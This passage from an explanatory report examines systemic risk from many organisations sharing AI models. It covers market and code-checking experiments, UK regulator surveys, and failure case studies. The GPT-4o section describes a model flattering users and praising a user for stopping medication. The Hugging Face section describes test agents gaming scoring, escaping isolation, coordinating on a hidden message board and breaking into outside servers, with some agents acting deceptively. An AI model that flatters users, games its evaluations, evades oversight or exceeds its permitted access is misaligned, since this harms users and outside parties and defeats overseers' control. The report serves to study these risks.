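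The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to every AI trader's instructions in every round. In the neutral version, the comments were mixed, and all three models still did better than noise traders. In the false version, all eight comments said the value signal was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. Tracking error in markets with only AI traders then reached five to seven times the level in markets with only noise traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% under neutral commentary to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Sonnet's orders made the price worse more often than they improved it.

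This shows how much damage shared information can do, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of sharing a model. The traders went wrong because they all received the same false instruction. Three different models each failed in separate markets, so a market that mixed them might well have failed too. The comparison also favors the noise traders, who trade at random and cannot be misled by anything they read. Human traders would have been a more informative comparison, since some of them might have ignored the commentary.

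The simulation was also small. Ross and colleagues used three models, with five random runs per condition in the first experiment and three in the second. Real markets have many related assets and traders who change their strategy after losing money. No one in the simulation tried to halt trading or cancel trades, so only the traders causing the mispricing could correct it.

### Models that write and models that check

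A firm that uses one model to write software and a second to check it needs to know how often the second misses the first's mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes the coincident-failure ratio, which is the checker's miss rate on the first model's flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means the two models fail independently. If the checker misses 64% of the first model's flaws but only 10% of flaws from elsewhere, the ratio is 6.4.

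The paper reports no new experiment and gives no measured ratio for any pair of models. It hypothesizes, but does not test, that models which write, defend and attack software will fail together if they have the same origins. It also predicts that the overlap in two models' training will be a better guide to their independence than the vendor's name. Google's and Writer's matching models fit that prediction, but a proper test would need many pairs whose training data are known.

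The closest measurements come from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 human programmers and found that their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed an initial test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

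Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 (about two-thirds) never failed. The other 5,452 must therefore have failed about 416 times each on average, which is slightly worse than the average single program. A group fails only when at least two of its members fail, and at least two programs failed on only 429 inputs, so these groups failed on nearly all of those inputs. A firm could not tell which kind of group it had without testing.

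*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of three programs from different models achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

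These experiments compare programs that do the same job. Goel and colleagues ran a test closer to one model checking another's work. They had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy, so a checker with this bias lets through the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

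### Forecasts, and whether people adopt the errors

Most organisations do not let a model decide everything alone, so it also matters whether people adopt its mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed it. By the averaging formula, three such forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while Spiro puts the figure at 1.3.

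That correlation overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A surprising event therefore pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if they have no shared bias. Suppose two people who know nothing about the questions make unrelated guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the answers are yes. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of both errors, and each person's own guess adds 0.04. The correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than the figure for the models.

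Two other results are better evidence that the models share a weakness. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The human crowd did better on the same questions, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. Much of the models' error was therefore avoidable, though the crowd may have had more recent news than the models, which received only the question and some background.

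Spiro then looked for signs that the errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict. But they also moved towards the correct answer, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models' apparent influence was no longer significant (p = 0.36). This is only weak evidence against the worry that people absorb a model's mistakes, because the test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. The later forecasts also date from just after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for about two months. Metaculus users are also practised forecasters, who may be less inclined to defer to a model than a busy claims handler.

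Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were too confident. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, although with so few subjects a change of that size could easily be chance. If the early similarity is real, the models learned existing human biases and did not introduce new ones. That would ease concerns about contamination, but staff who take over from a failed model may still be inclined to make some of the same mistakes.

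All of these experiments measure whether systems make the same mistakes, but not whether anyone could reverse the resulting decisions. Ross and colleagues' market experiment could be adapted to test reversibility. Researchers could reveal halfway through that the commentary was false, give someone the power to stop trading, and record how long the correction took and how many trades could no longer be cancelled.

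## Surveys of who relies on the same models and who could switch

Shared errors do more damage when many organisations use the same models for important decisions and few of them can change supplier. Financial regulators ask firms which models they use for such decisions and whether they could switch. Their figures leave out hospitals, employers and most public agencies, so they cannot show how far different parts of the economy rely on the same model.

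### Four kinds of sharing

Surveys mostly count providers, the companies that supply AI models or the computers they run on. Two insurers with the same provider may use different models. If the provider's systems go down, both insurers lose service, but they won't necessarily make the same mistakes on the same claims.

Two insurers that use the same model will probably share its weaknesses, even if one rents it from the developer and the other gets it inside a claims product. Insurers that have each downloaded and adjusted the same released model may still share some of its weaknesses, but each has to repair its own version. Two insurers with unrelated models may still buy the same data or read the same news. A false report can then mislead both, as the false commentary did in the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues, and changing models would not help.

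Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the joint failure of several models with similar training data or designs. Counting providers gives a rough indication of the first risk but can completely miss the second.

### How concentrated the providers are

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, survey firms about AI every two years. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) is based on responses from 118 firms. The survey asked them to list their top three outside providers for each of cloud computing, models and data. The Bank then calculated the three largest providers' share of all the names given.

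The latest survey had a deadline of 31 July 2026 (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), and the regulators published the results on 26 October. The table compares the main figures, taken from the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), with the earlier ones.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
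| AI uses supplied by outside companies | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the top three cloud providers | Somewhat above 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Share of the top three model providers | 18% | 44% | 54% |

The last two columns are not strictly comparable. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed. It also says that 196 firms took part in 2026, but most of the detailed results come from the 105 that completed the full survey and describe those firms, not the whole sector. The definition of the model figure also changed, from a share of the providers that firms named in 2024 to a share of their reported relationships in 2026 with companies that offer models through an API, the connection a firm's software uses to send requests to a model.

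Even when measured perfectly, the top three providers' share of mentions is a poor measure of how many firms depend on one provider. Suppose 100 firms each name three model providers. All of them name provider A, and their other choices are all different. A then has a third of the mentions and the top three have 34%, although every firm uses A. If each firm instead names only one provider, and 18 firms name each of the three largest, the top three's share rises to 54%, but no provider serves more than 18% of firms.

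A regulator worried about a single point of failure would learn more from the share of firms that use each provider. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that, in an international sample, 76% of the financial firms that responded used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. Since the first two figures add up to 133%, at least 33% of the firms must have used both OpenAI's and Google's models.

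That overlap could mean that many firms already have a second model to switch to, or that they use one company's model to answer customers and the other's to write software, and have never tried either on the other job. The same report found that 48% of the regulators it surveyed also used OpenAI's models. A regulator that used the same model to look for errors at the firms it supervises might miss the same errors they do, but the 48% figure doesn't show what regulators use the models for.

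### What the models decide

A firm that uses OpenAI's model to summarise meetings counts the same in these figures as one that uses it to refuse insurance claims. The UK surveys partly capture this difference by asking firms to rate the materiality of each AI use, meaning how much it affects customers, business decisions or the firm's finances.

In 2024, firms rated 16% of the uses supplied by outside companies as high-materiality, the same proportion as for all uses. Outside companies therefore supplied about a third of high-materiality uses, the same as their share of all uses. Lewis Silkin reports that they supplied 53% of high-materiality uses by 2026. Reliance on suppliers seems to have grown faster for uses where mistakes matter more, although the change in respondents may explain some of the rise.

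These suppliers may not all sell the same kind of AI. In 2024 the most common technique was gradient boosting, at 32% of uses, which combines many small decision trees. The transformer models behind chatbots made up only 10%. A bank can train a gradient boosting model on its own records, so two banks using the technique may still have quite different models. But by 2026, generative AI, which produces text, images or code, accounted for 56% of reported systems. Fewer companies train these models from scratch, so more uses are likely to rely on the same few models.

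People still make most of the decisions in which AI agents are involved. In 2026, 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but most of these agents only recommended actions. Just 2% of respondents, or about two of the roughly 105 firms that answered, had given any agent broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments. A person can easily reject a wrong recommendation if they have time to check it, but the survey results do not show how often people disagree with agents' recommendations. The results also cover only agents, so they exclude systems such as fraud filters that block payments automatically.

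The surveys also show that a few firms have a large share of the AI systems. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the systems reported in 2026 and 62% of the high-materiality ones. If those ten relied on one model, an average across all the firms might not show it. Lewis Silkin's summary does not break down the high-materiality systems by model provider, but a regulator could cover most of them by asking those ten firms which providers they use. It would also need to ask how many decisions each system makes, because a filter that screens ten million payments and a tool that assesses a few large loans each count as one system.

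Some firms may not know which models they rely on. Firms in the 2024 survey expected "embedded or hidden" models to be among the risks that would grow most over the next three years. A vendor may also change the model inside a finished product after a bank has bought it.

### What regulators monitor

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, asked its members in early 2025 how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), says that a large majority collected data on adoption, though they defined AI in different ways. Only a few asked firms how critical their AI applications were, and few collected data on whether AI was causing firms to act alike in markets.

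Some authorities assessed that last risk together with the concentration of suppliers. This is a reasonable first step, but it could lead them to underestimate or overestimate the risk. Experiments have found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers, so buying from more suppliers may leave errors correlated. And firms that share a supplier may use its models for such different purposes that their errors hardly overlap. To find out how much errors overlap, an authority would need to see how several firms' systems handled the same cases, which means collecting decisions as well as contracts.

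The FSB also suggested indicators of how critical, concentrated and replaceable AI suppliers are. In October 2025, it found that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently making limited use of it for critical functions. The UK figures suggest that this finding may already be out of date for the UK.

The Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER replied to the FSB's 2026 consultation on sound practices for firms that adopt AI. Its reply, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, warns that a firm may struggle to reconstruct how its data, models and staff produced a decision that a customer disputes, and asks for a case study of a disputed credit or fraud decision. A firm that cannot trace one such decision will also have trouble finding the many others with the same fault, which it must do before it can reverse them.

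### Being entitled to leave and being able to

A company with a faulty model can usually end the contract, but it still has to pay claims or screen payments the next day. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on who controls AI, Tran (2026) uses "retained option value" to mean the practical scope to change course after an organisation has committed resources to a technology. The organisation might modify the system, switch providers, return to a simpler process, or drop the application and keep the underlying service going.

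Tran treats this as a quality to look for and does not calculate it, but the example of option value from the start of this reference can give it a rough size. A deployment earns 10 this year, and next year it either earns 40 or loses 60, with equal chance. Suppose the firm knows at the start of next year which it will be, the loss builds up evenly over the year, and the firm cannot stop until it has a replacement. If replacement takes a fraction t of the year, the expected value is

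10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 60t = 30 − 30t

An immediate replacement gives 30, one that takes six months gives 15, and one that takes the whole year gives nothing. The firm's contract is the same in all three cases, but in the last it is no better off than if it had no right to leave.

According to Tran, a firm leaving a cloud provider may spend that time rewriting software for a different API, moving large datasets, replacing the tools that control access and monitor the service, rebuilding any customised models, and retraining staff. Returning to human decisions also takes time if the staff have lost practice. Tran therefore counts a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as good evidence that an organisation can leave, and a list of other vendors or a contractual right to terminate as weaker evidence.

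Tran imagines two hospitals. At one, a committee can order an AI system suspended, but the hospital has no safe way to run the service without it. The other could easily switch systems, but nobody there is obliged to consider evidence that the current one is failing. Both would keep using a faulty system. Buying a spare model would help only the first, while the second needs someone with the duty and authority to act on complaints.

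The UK survey suggests that many firms are more likely to have the right to switch providers than the ability to do so. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace, and only a minority had tested their exit plans. Lewis Silkin does not say how large the minority was or how long a replacement would take. Replacing a model may be quicker than leaving a cloud provider if the firm only has to redirect its requests, but the firm would still need to check the new model's answers before using it to decide claims.

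The survey also found that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from outside companies. For outside systems, most firms relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract, so they may have to wait for the vendor to explain a fault before they can correct it. Firms also reported monitoring systems in use much less often than reviewing them before launch, so they may be slow to notice faults.

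The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and understand any reliance on a single model. The Bank of England wrote in April 2026 that a joint group of regulators and industry was working on concentration among model providers. Test results are still needed to show whether firms can meet the FCA's expectations.

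### Outages, retirements and crowded fallbacks

An organisation may have to switch because its provider has stopped working. *ИИ-индустрия набрала долгов на $305 млрд* (2026), a Russian news report on a warning from the Bank of England, cites recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's infrastructure as a sign of how exposed firms are when they use a single supplier for critical services. An outage is easier to notice than a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. But the resulting delay may have irreversible effects, as a delay did for the couple who missed an investment deadline while their accounts were restricted.

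When a provider retires a model, the firms using it may get notice and time to prepare. The replacement can still give different results in some cases, so the firms have to repeat their tests. Retirement can also make old mistakes harder to correct. If a customer disputes a refusal from last year and the model that produced it is no longer available, the firm cannot rerun the case to find out what went wrong and has to rely on whatever records it kept.

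A second provider can offer protection in both situations, but it may depend on the same infrastructure as the first. The Financial Stability Board notes that some global technology companies now supply both AI models and the computing power that runs them. In the UK figures, the top three cloud providers have a larger share than the top three model providers. A bank that uses models from two developers could therefore lose both if one data centre fails.

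The second provider may also be too busy. Suppose one provider handles 40 of every 100 requests in a market, and the others handle the remaining 60 and could take on 20% more. If the first fails and all its customers switch, the others can absorb only 12 of the 40 requests, so 70% of the displaced requests go unanswered. Each customer could still have passed an exit test on an ordinary day, when no one else was switching. To find out whether the fallbacks would work, a regulator would have to get many firms to switch at the same time, or at least add up the spare capacity they are counting on and compare it with what the other providers have.

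## Failures at machine speed, from 2010 to 2026

Accidents sometimes test many organisations' recovery plans on the same day, which a regulator would find hard to arrange. Five well-documented failures between 2010 and 2026 show how long recovery took and what nobody could undo. The first three involved ordinary software, and the last two involved large AI models. None involved many institutions making the same wrong decision because they had all rented the same model, so the failures are evidence about only parts of the problem.

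### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

At 2:32 that afternoon, a US fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by others' trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised trading volume and kept the program selling fast. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official findings. E-Mini prices fell by more than 5% in the last few minutes before 2:45.

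At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, without anyone having to diagnose the problem first. Prices then steadied and began to rise. Slides by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (SEC and CFTC, 2010) date the start of the rebound to this pause. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although a single episode cannot show what prices would have done without it. The pause did not stop the fund manager's program, which kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

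It also covered only one market. At about 2:45 buyers began to disappear from the market for individual shares. Many firms trading there had set their programs to hold back if prices moved too far, even though they had not all bought the same program. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how these thresholds took effect while other firms, which normally filled customers' orders themselves, sent most of those orders to the exchanges. Each precaution made sense for the firm that took it, but together they left sellers with almost nobody to sell to. Some trades went through at less than a penny a share and others at $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at.

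Most share prices were back near their earlier levels by about 3:00, but the trades were harder to undo. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel only trades priced more than 60% away from the 2:40 price. That covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. If a share was priced at $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it for $15 would have got it back, because the sale was 62.5% below the earlier price, while one who sold for $17 would have had to accept the loss of $23 a share.

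The exchanges had reason to limit which trades they cancelled, because cancelling a trade can hurt the person on the other side. If the buyer at $15 had already resold the share for $38, the cancellation undid the purchase but not the resale. The buyer then had to find another share to deliver, perhaps at $40, which turned a $23 profit into a $2 loss. Cancelling more trades would have returned shares to more sellers but caused more losses of this kind.

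The regulators' main response was to stop such trades earlier. In June 2010, the SEC approved rules that halt trading in a share for five minutes across all US markets if its price moves 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. A pause on one exchange would no longer leave the same share trading on another.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

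Knight Capital was a US broker that executed share orders for other firms. Before 1 August 2012, it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders, but missed the eighth. When the market opened that day, an old, disused function on that server started up and kept sending orders without registering that Knight had already filled them. No other firm used the faulty program, so Knight shared only the market with other firms.

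The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* reports that an error led Knight's system to obtain over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, while processing 212 small customer orders. This took 45 minutes, a rate of nearly 1,500 executions a second. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, gives 4 million as the number of orders sent, but the SEC's figure counts completed trades.

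Knight had an earlier chance to find the fault. According to the SEC, its systems sent staff emails before the market opened that referred to the router and identified an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff knew that something was wrong but not what. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, orders kept going out while they looked for the cause, because Knight had not linked its risk monitor to anything that could stop orders automatically.

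Staff made matters worse while attempting a repair. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began running the old function too. Returning to the previous version is normally the safest response to a bad update, but here the previous version contained the fault. Knight could have disconnected the router without understanding the problem. Doing so would have interrupted customers' orders, which may be why a firm hesitates to do it, but the interruption would have been much easier to compensate for than what followed.

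*In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) put the loss at $440 million a week later, and *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) put it at more than $460 million. Either figure averages about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have saved around $400 million, though the true saving depends on when Knight built up its positions and how it sold them.

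Most of Knight's trades stood because their prices were not extreme enough to cancel. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges had fixed their cancellation thresholds in advance, so that traders would know which deals were safe to rely on. When an error affected many stocks at once, a trade had to be at least 30% away from a reference price to be cancelled. Only six stocks had trades that met this test. In the others, Knight had traded at unfavourable but plausible prices with people who had every reason to think it meant to. The rule protects the market from absurd prices, but a firm that sends unintended orders at plausible prices must still honour the trades.

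Knight therefore had to sell billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions at a loss, and came close to bankruptcy before investors rescued it with $400 million. Much of the loss was a transfer to other traders, who kept their gains, but Knight could not recover the money. A rival firm merged with it the next year.

### The CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a faulty update that made them crash. The case shows how a fault in one supplier's product can create more repairs than the affected organisations can make at once. However, it involved shared software rather than a shared AI model, and the machines crashed rather than producing wrong decisions about loans or patients.

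According to CrowdStrike's post-incident review, the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike had sent the file to every customer at once instead of trying it on a small group first, so any online computer with the affected version could receive it during those 78 minutes.

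A crash is easy to notice, and CrowdStrike found the cause and withdrew the file quickly by the standards of large software failures. But a computer that crashed every time it started could not reliably download the corrected file. Some recovered after repeated restarts. Many of the rest needed a technician, often in person, to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, the technician might first need a recovery key. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours of work.

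CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July about 99% of its Windows installations were online again, compared with before the update. It had withdrawn the faulty file after 78 minutes, but recovery took about ten days. The length of time the file was available is therefore a poor measure of how serious the failure was.

A supplier can fix a shared product for every customer with a single repair only if that repair can still reach the failed systems. When the product is installed on customers' machines, the fault that needs fixing may also cut off the supplier's access to them.

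Many losses remained even after the systems were fully repaired. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and its delays continued after other airlines had largely recovered. A passenger could get a refund and a later flight but might still have missed a funeral. Delta's slower recovery suggests that the same fault can cause different losses at different organisations, depending on how quickly each can get its systems and staff back in order.

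### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version agreed with users too readily and praised poor ideas. OpenAI had reported about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users the month before. Because they used the model through OpenAI's servers, one update could change the answers given to a very large number of them.

According to OpenAI's published review, the new version did well in automated tests, and users in trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it. Users' approval was not a reliable check on a model that agreed with them too much, because they liked being agreed with. After the release, users began to post examples, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

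Late that Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI restored the model itself almost exactly because it still had the earlier version and controlled the servers, so no technician had to visit anyone's computer.

Restoring the earlier version of the model did not undo the conversations users had already had. In one widely shared example, the model praised a user for stopping their medication. Such posts show what the model wrote, but not whether anyone acted on it. Someone who did might have told their family, left a job or spent their savings before the earlier version returned. Waghmare and Sufi class content sent to outsiders as irreversible, which seems to fit advice.

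OpenAI could not easily compensate these people either, because it did not know who they were. A bank that wrongly blocks a payment can identify the customer from its records, but a conversation containing bad advice looks like any other. Finding the harmful cases would have meant reading an enormous number of private conversations and learning what each person did next. If one in 100,000 weekly users made a serious decision because of the update, that would be about 5,000 people, though the true number is unknown and may be much smaller.

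Of the five failures, this one is closest to the concern about shared models, because one flaw affected many people's decisions at once. A second opinion from a friend, a doctor or an unrelated model would have exposed some of the flattery, but only if the user asked for one and the other model did not flatter users too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. Some of the test's tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to fool the scoring, first inside OpenAI's systems and then outside.

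Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

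Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. They could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

This case shows how copies of a model can spread a problem among themselves. It is still not shared model dependence, because one company ran all the agents in one series of tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, so every copy could have inherited the tendency. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

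Other things the agents had in common may have mattered as much. They used the same internal service to download software, which gave them somewhere to leave messages. They also shared the impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board. A few that found it objected to the attack and refused to take part, so having the same model did not guarantee the same behaviour.

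Using different models might not have contained the problem either. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied techniques that the main model's agents had found. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. This resembles the contagion that Nagaraj and Lee describe, in which a fault passes through a shared tool. Separating the effect of the model from that of the service would require repeating the test with unrelated models and the same service, and then with one model and no way for its agents to communicate, which nobody has reported doing.

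The break-in spread before the people responsible noticed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the whole attack to 9–13 July and reports 17,600 actions, most of which failed. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own systems to 11–13 July, so the earlier dates probably include preparation elsewhere.

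OpenAI had received warnings weeks before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Someone could have acted on the alert two weeks before the break-in, so faster detection alone would not have helped.

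On 4 July the agents used the shared service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI took it offline, removed the agents' access and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. The leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues found agents communicating through the new service by the next afternoon, about 20 hours after the start of the first new run they examined. OpenAI had restored the service but left the agents with the same tasks and another way to exchange messages.

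Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the intrusion. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from another developer that they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

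The attack had largely wound down by then, and OpenAI had not stopped it. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Other agents kept working their way into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when unusual activity triggered an alert there. OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the compromise began. It believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim does not show how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar failure.

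Withdrawing the model took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI ended the active ExploitGym runs soon after the alert and blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July its teams reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down a copy it had overlooked. OpenAI controlled all of these copies and had a strong reason to find them. A developer could not expect to withdraw a model as fast, if at all, once thousands of other organisations had downloaded it.

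Much of the damage was repairable. Hugging Face closed the way in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The agents had proposed a change to one of the company's private programs, but the change never reached a working product.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and moved some private data into public ones, where other people might have found it. This copying could not be undone. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the cybersecurity tests.

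The agents' own restraint may partly explain why so little was lost. Forlini quotes Hugging Face engineer Adrien Carreira as saying that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The incident therefore does not show how well Hugging Face could have recovered if the agents had used their access to delete its data.

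The investigation itself gives a small example of a checker that shares the weaknesses of what it checks. The records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, analyse them. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to check, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. The investigators caught this mistake but warn that they probably missed others.

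### What the five cases can and cannot show

| | Flash Crash | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike | GPT-4o | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was shared | Markets and similar safety rules | Only the market | Security software and its updates | One model on OpenAI's servers | One model for about 95% of the attackers, and one internal service |
| How fast harm grew | Futures fell over 5% in under five minutes | Over 4 million trades in 45 minutes | About 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes | Unknown, over about four days | From one foothold to several groups of servers in under 13 hours |
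| When it was noticed | Automatically, at 2:45:28 | Warnings before the market opened, but nobody acted | Within 78 minutes | By the third day | First signs in late May, link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| What was stopped | Futures trading, for five seconds | The faulty orders, after 45 minutes | The update, after 78 minutes | The new version, by about 29 April | The test by 20 July, the last known copy of the model on 29 July |
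| What was restored | Most prices, and over 20,000 cancelled trades | Trades in six stocks | About 99% of installations in ten days | The earlier version | Servers and credentials |
| What stayed final | Trades inside the 60% limit | A loss of over $460 million | Cancelled flights and other missed services | Advice that people had acted on | Copies of private code and data |

These cases are well known because correction came too late for somebody, so they cannot show how often that happens. Five cases like these could remain if organisations had 1,000 serious automated faults in these years and caught 995 in time, or if they had only ten and caught five. The share not caught in time would be 0.5% in the first scenario and 50% in the second.

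Faults that people catch early usually leave little public record. The first outage would have been a success for OpenAI's response team, and outsiders might have heard nothing about it, if the agents had not found a new way to communicate after the company rebuilt its service in early July. California's civil suit against OpenAI gives some idea of how many incidents may remain private. According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that cites NBC News, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control of agents in testing but made only 27 public. Even if confirmed, that count would not show how many of the cases OpenAI corrected before they did lasting harm.

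## Mass decisions by one public system, and why refunds came late

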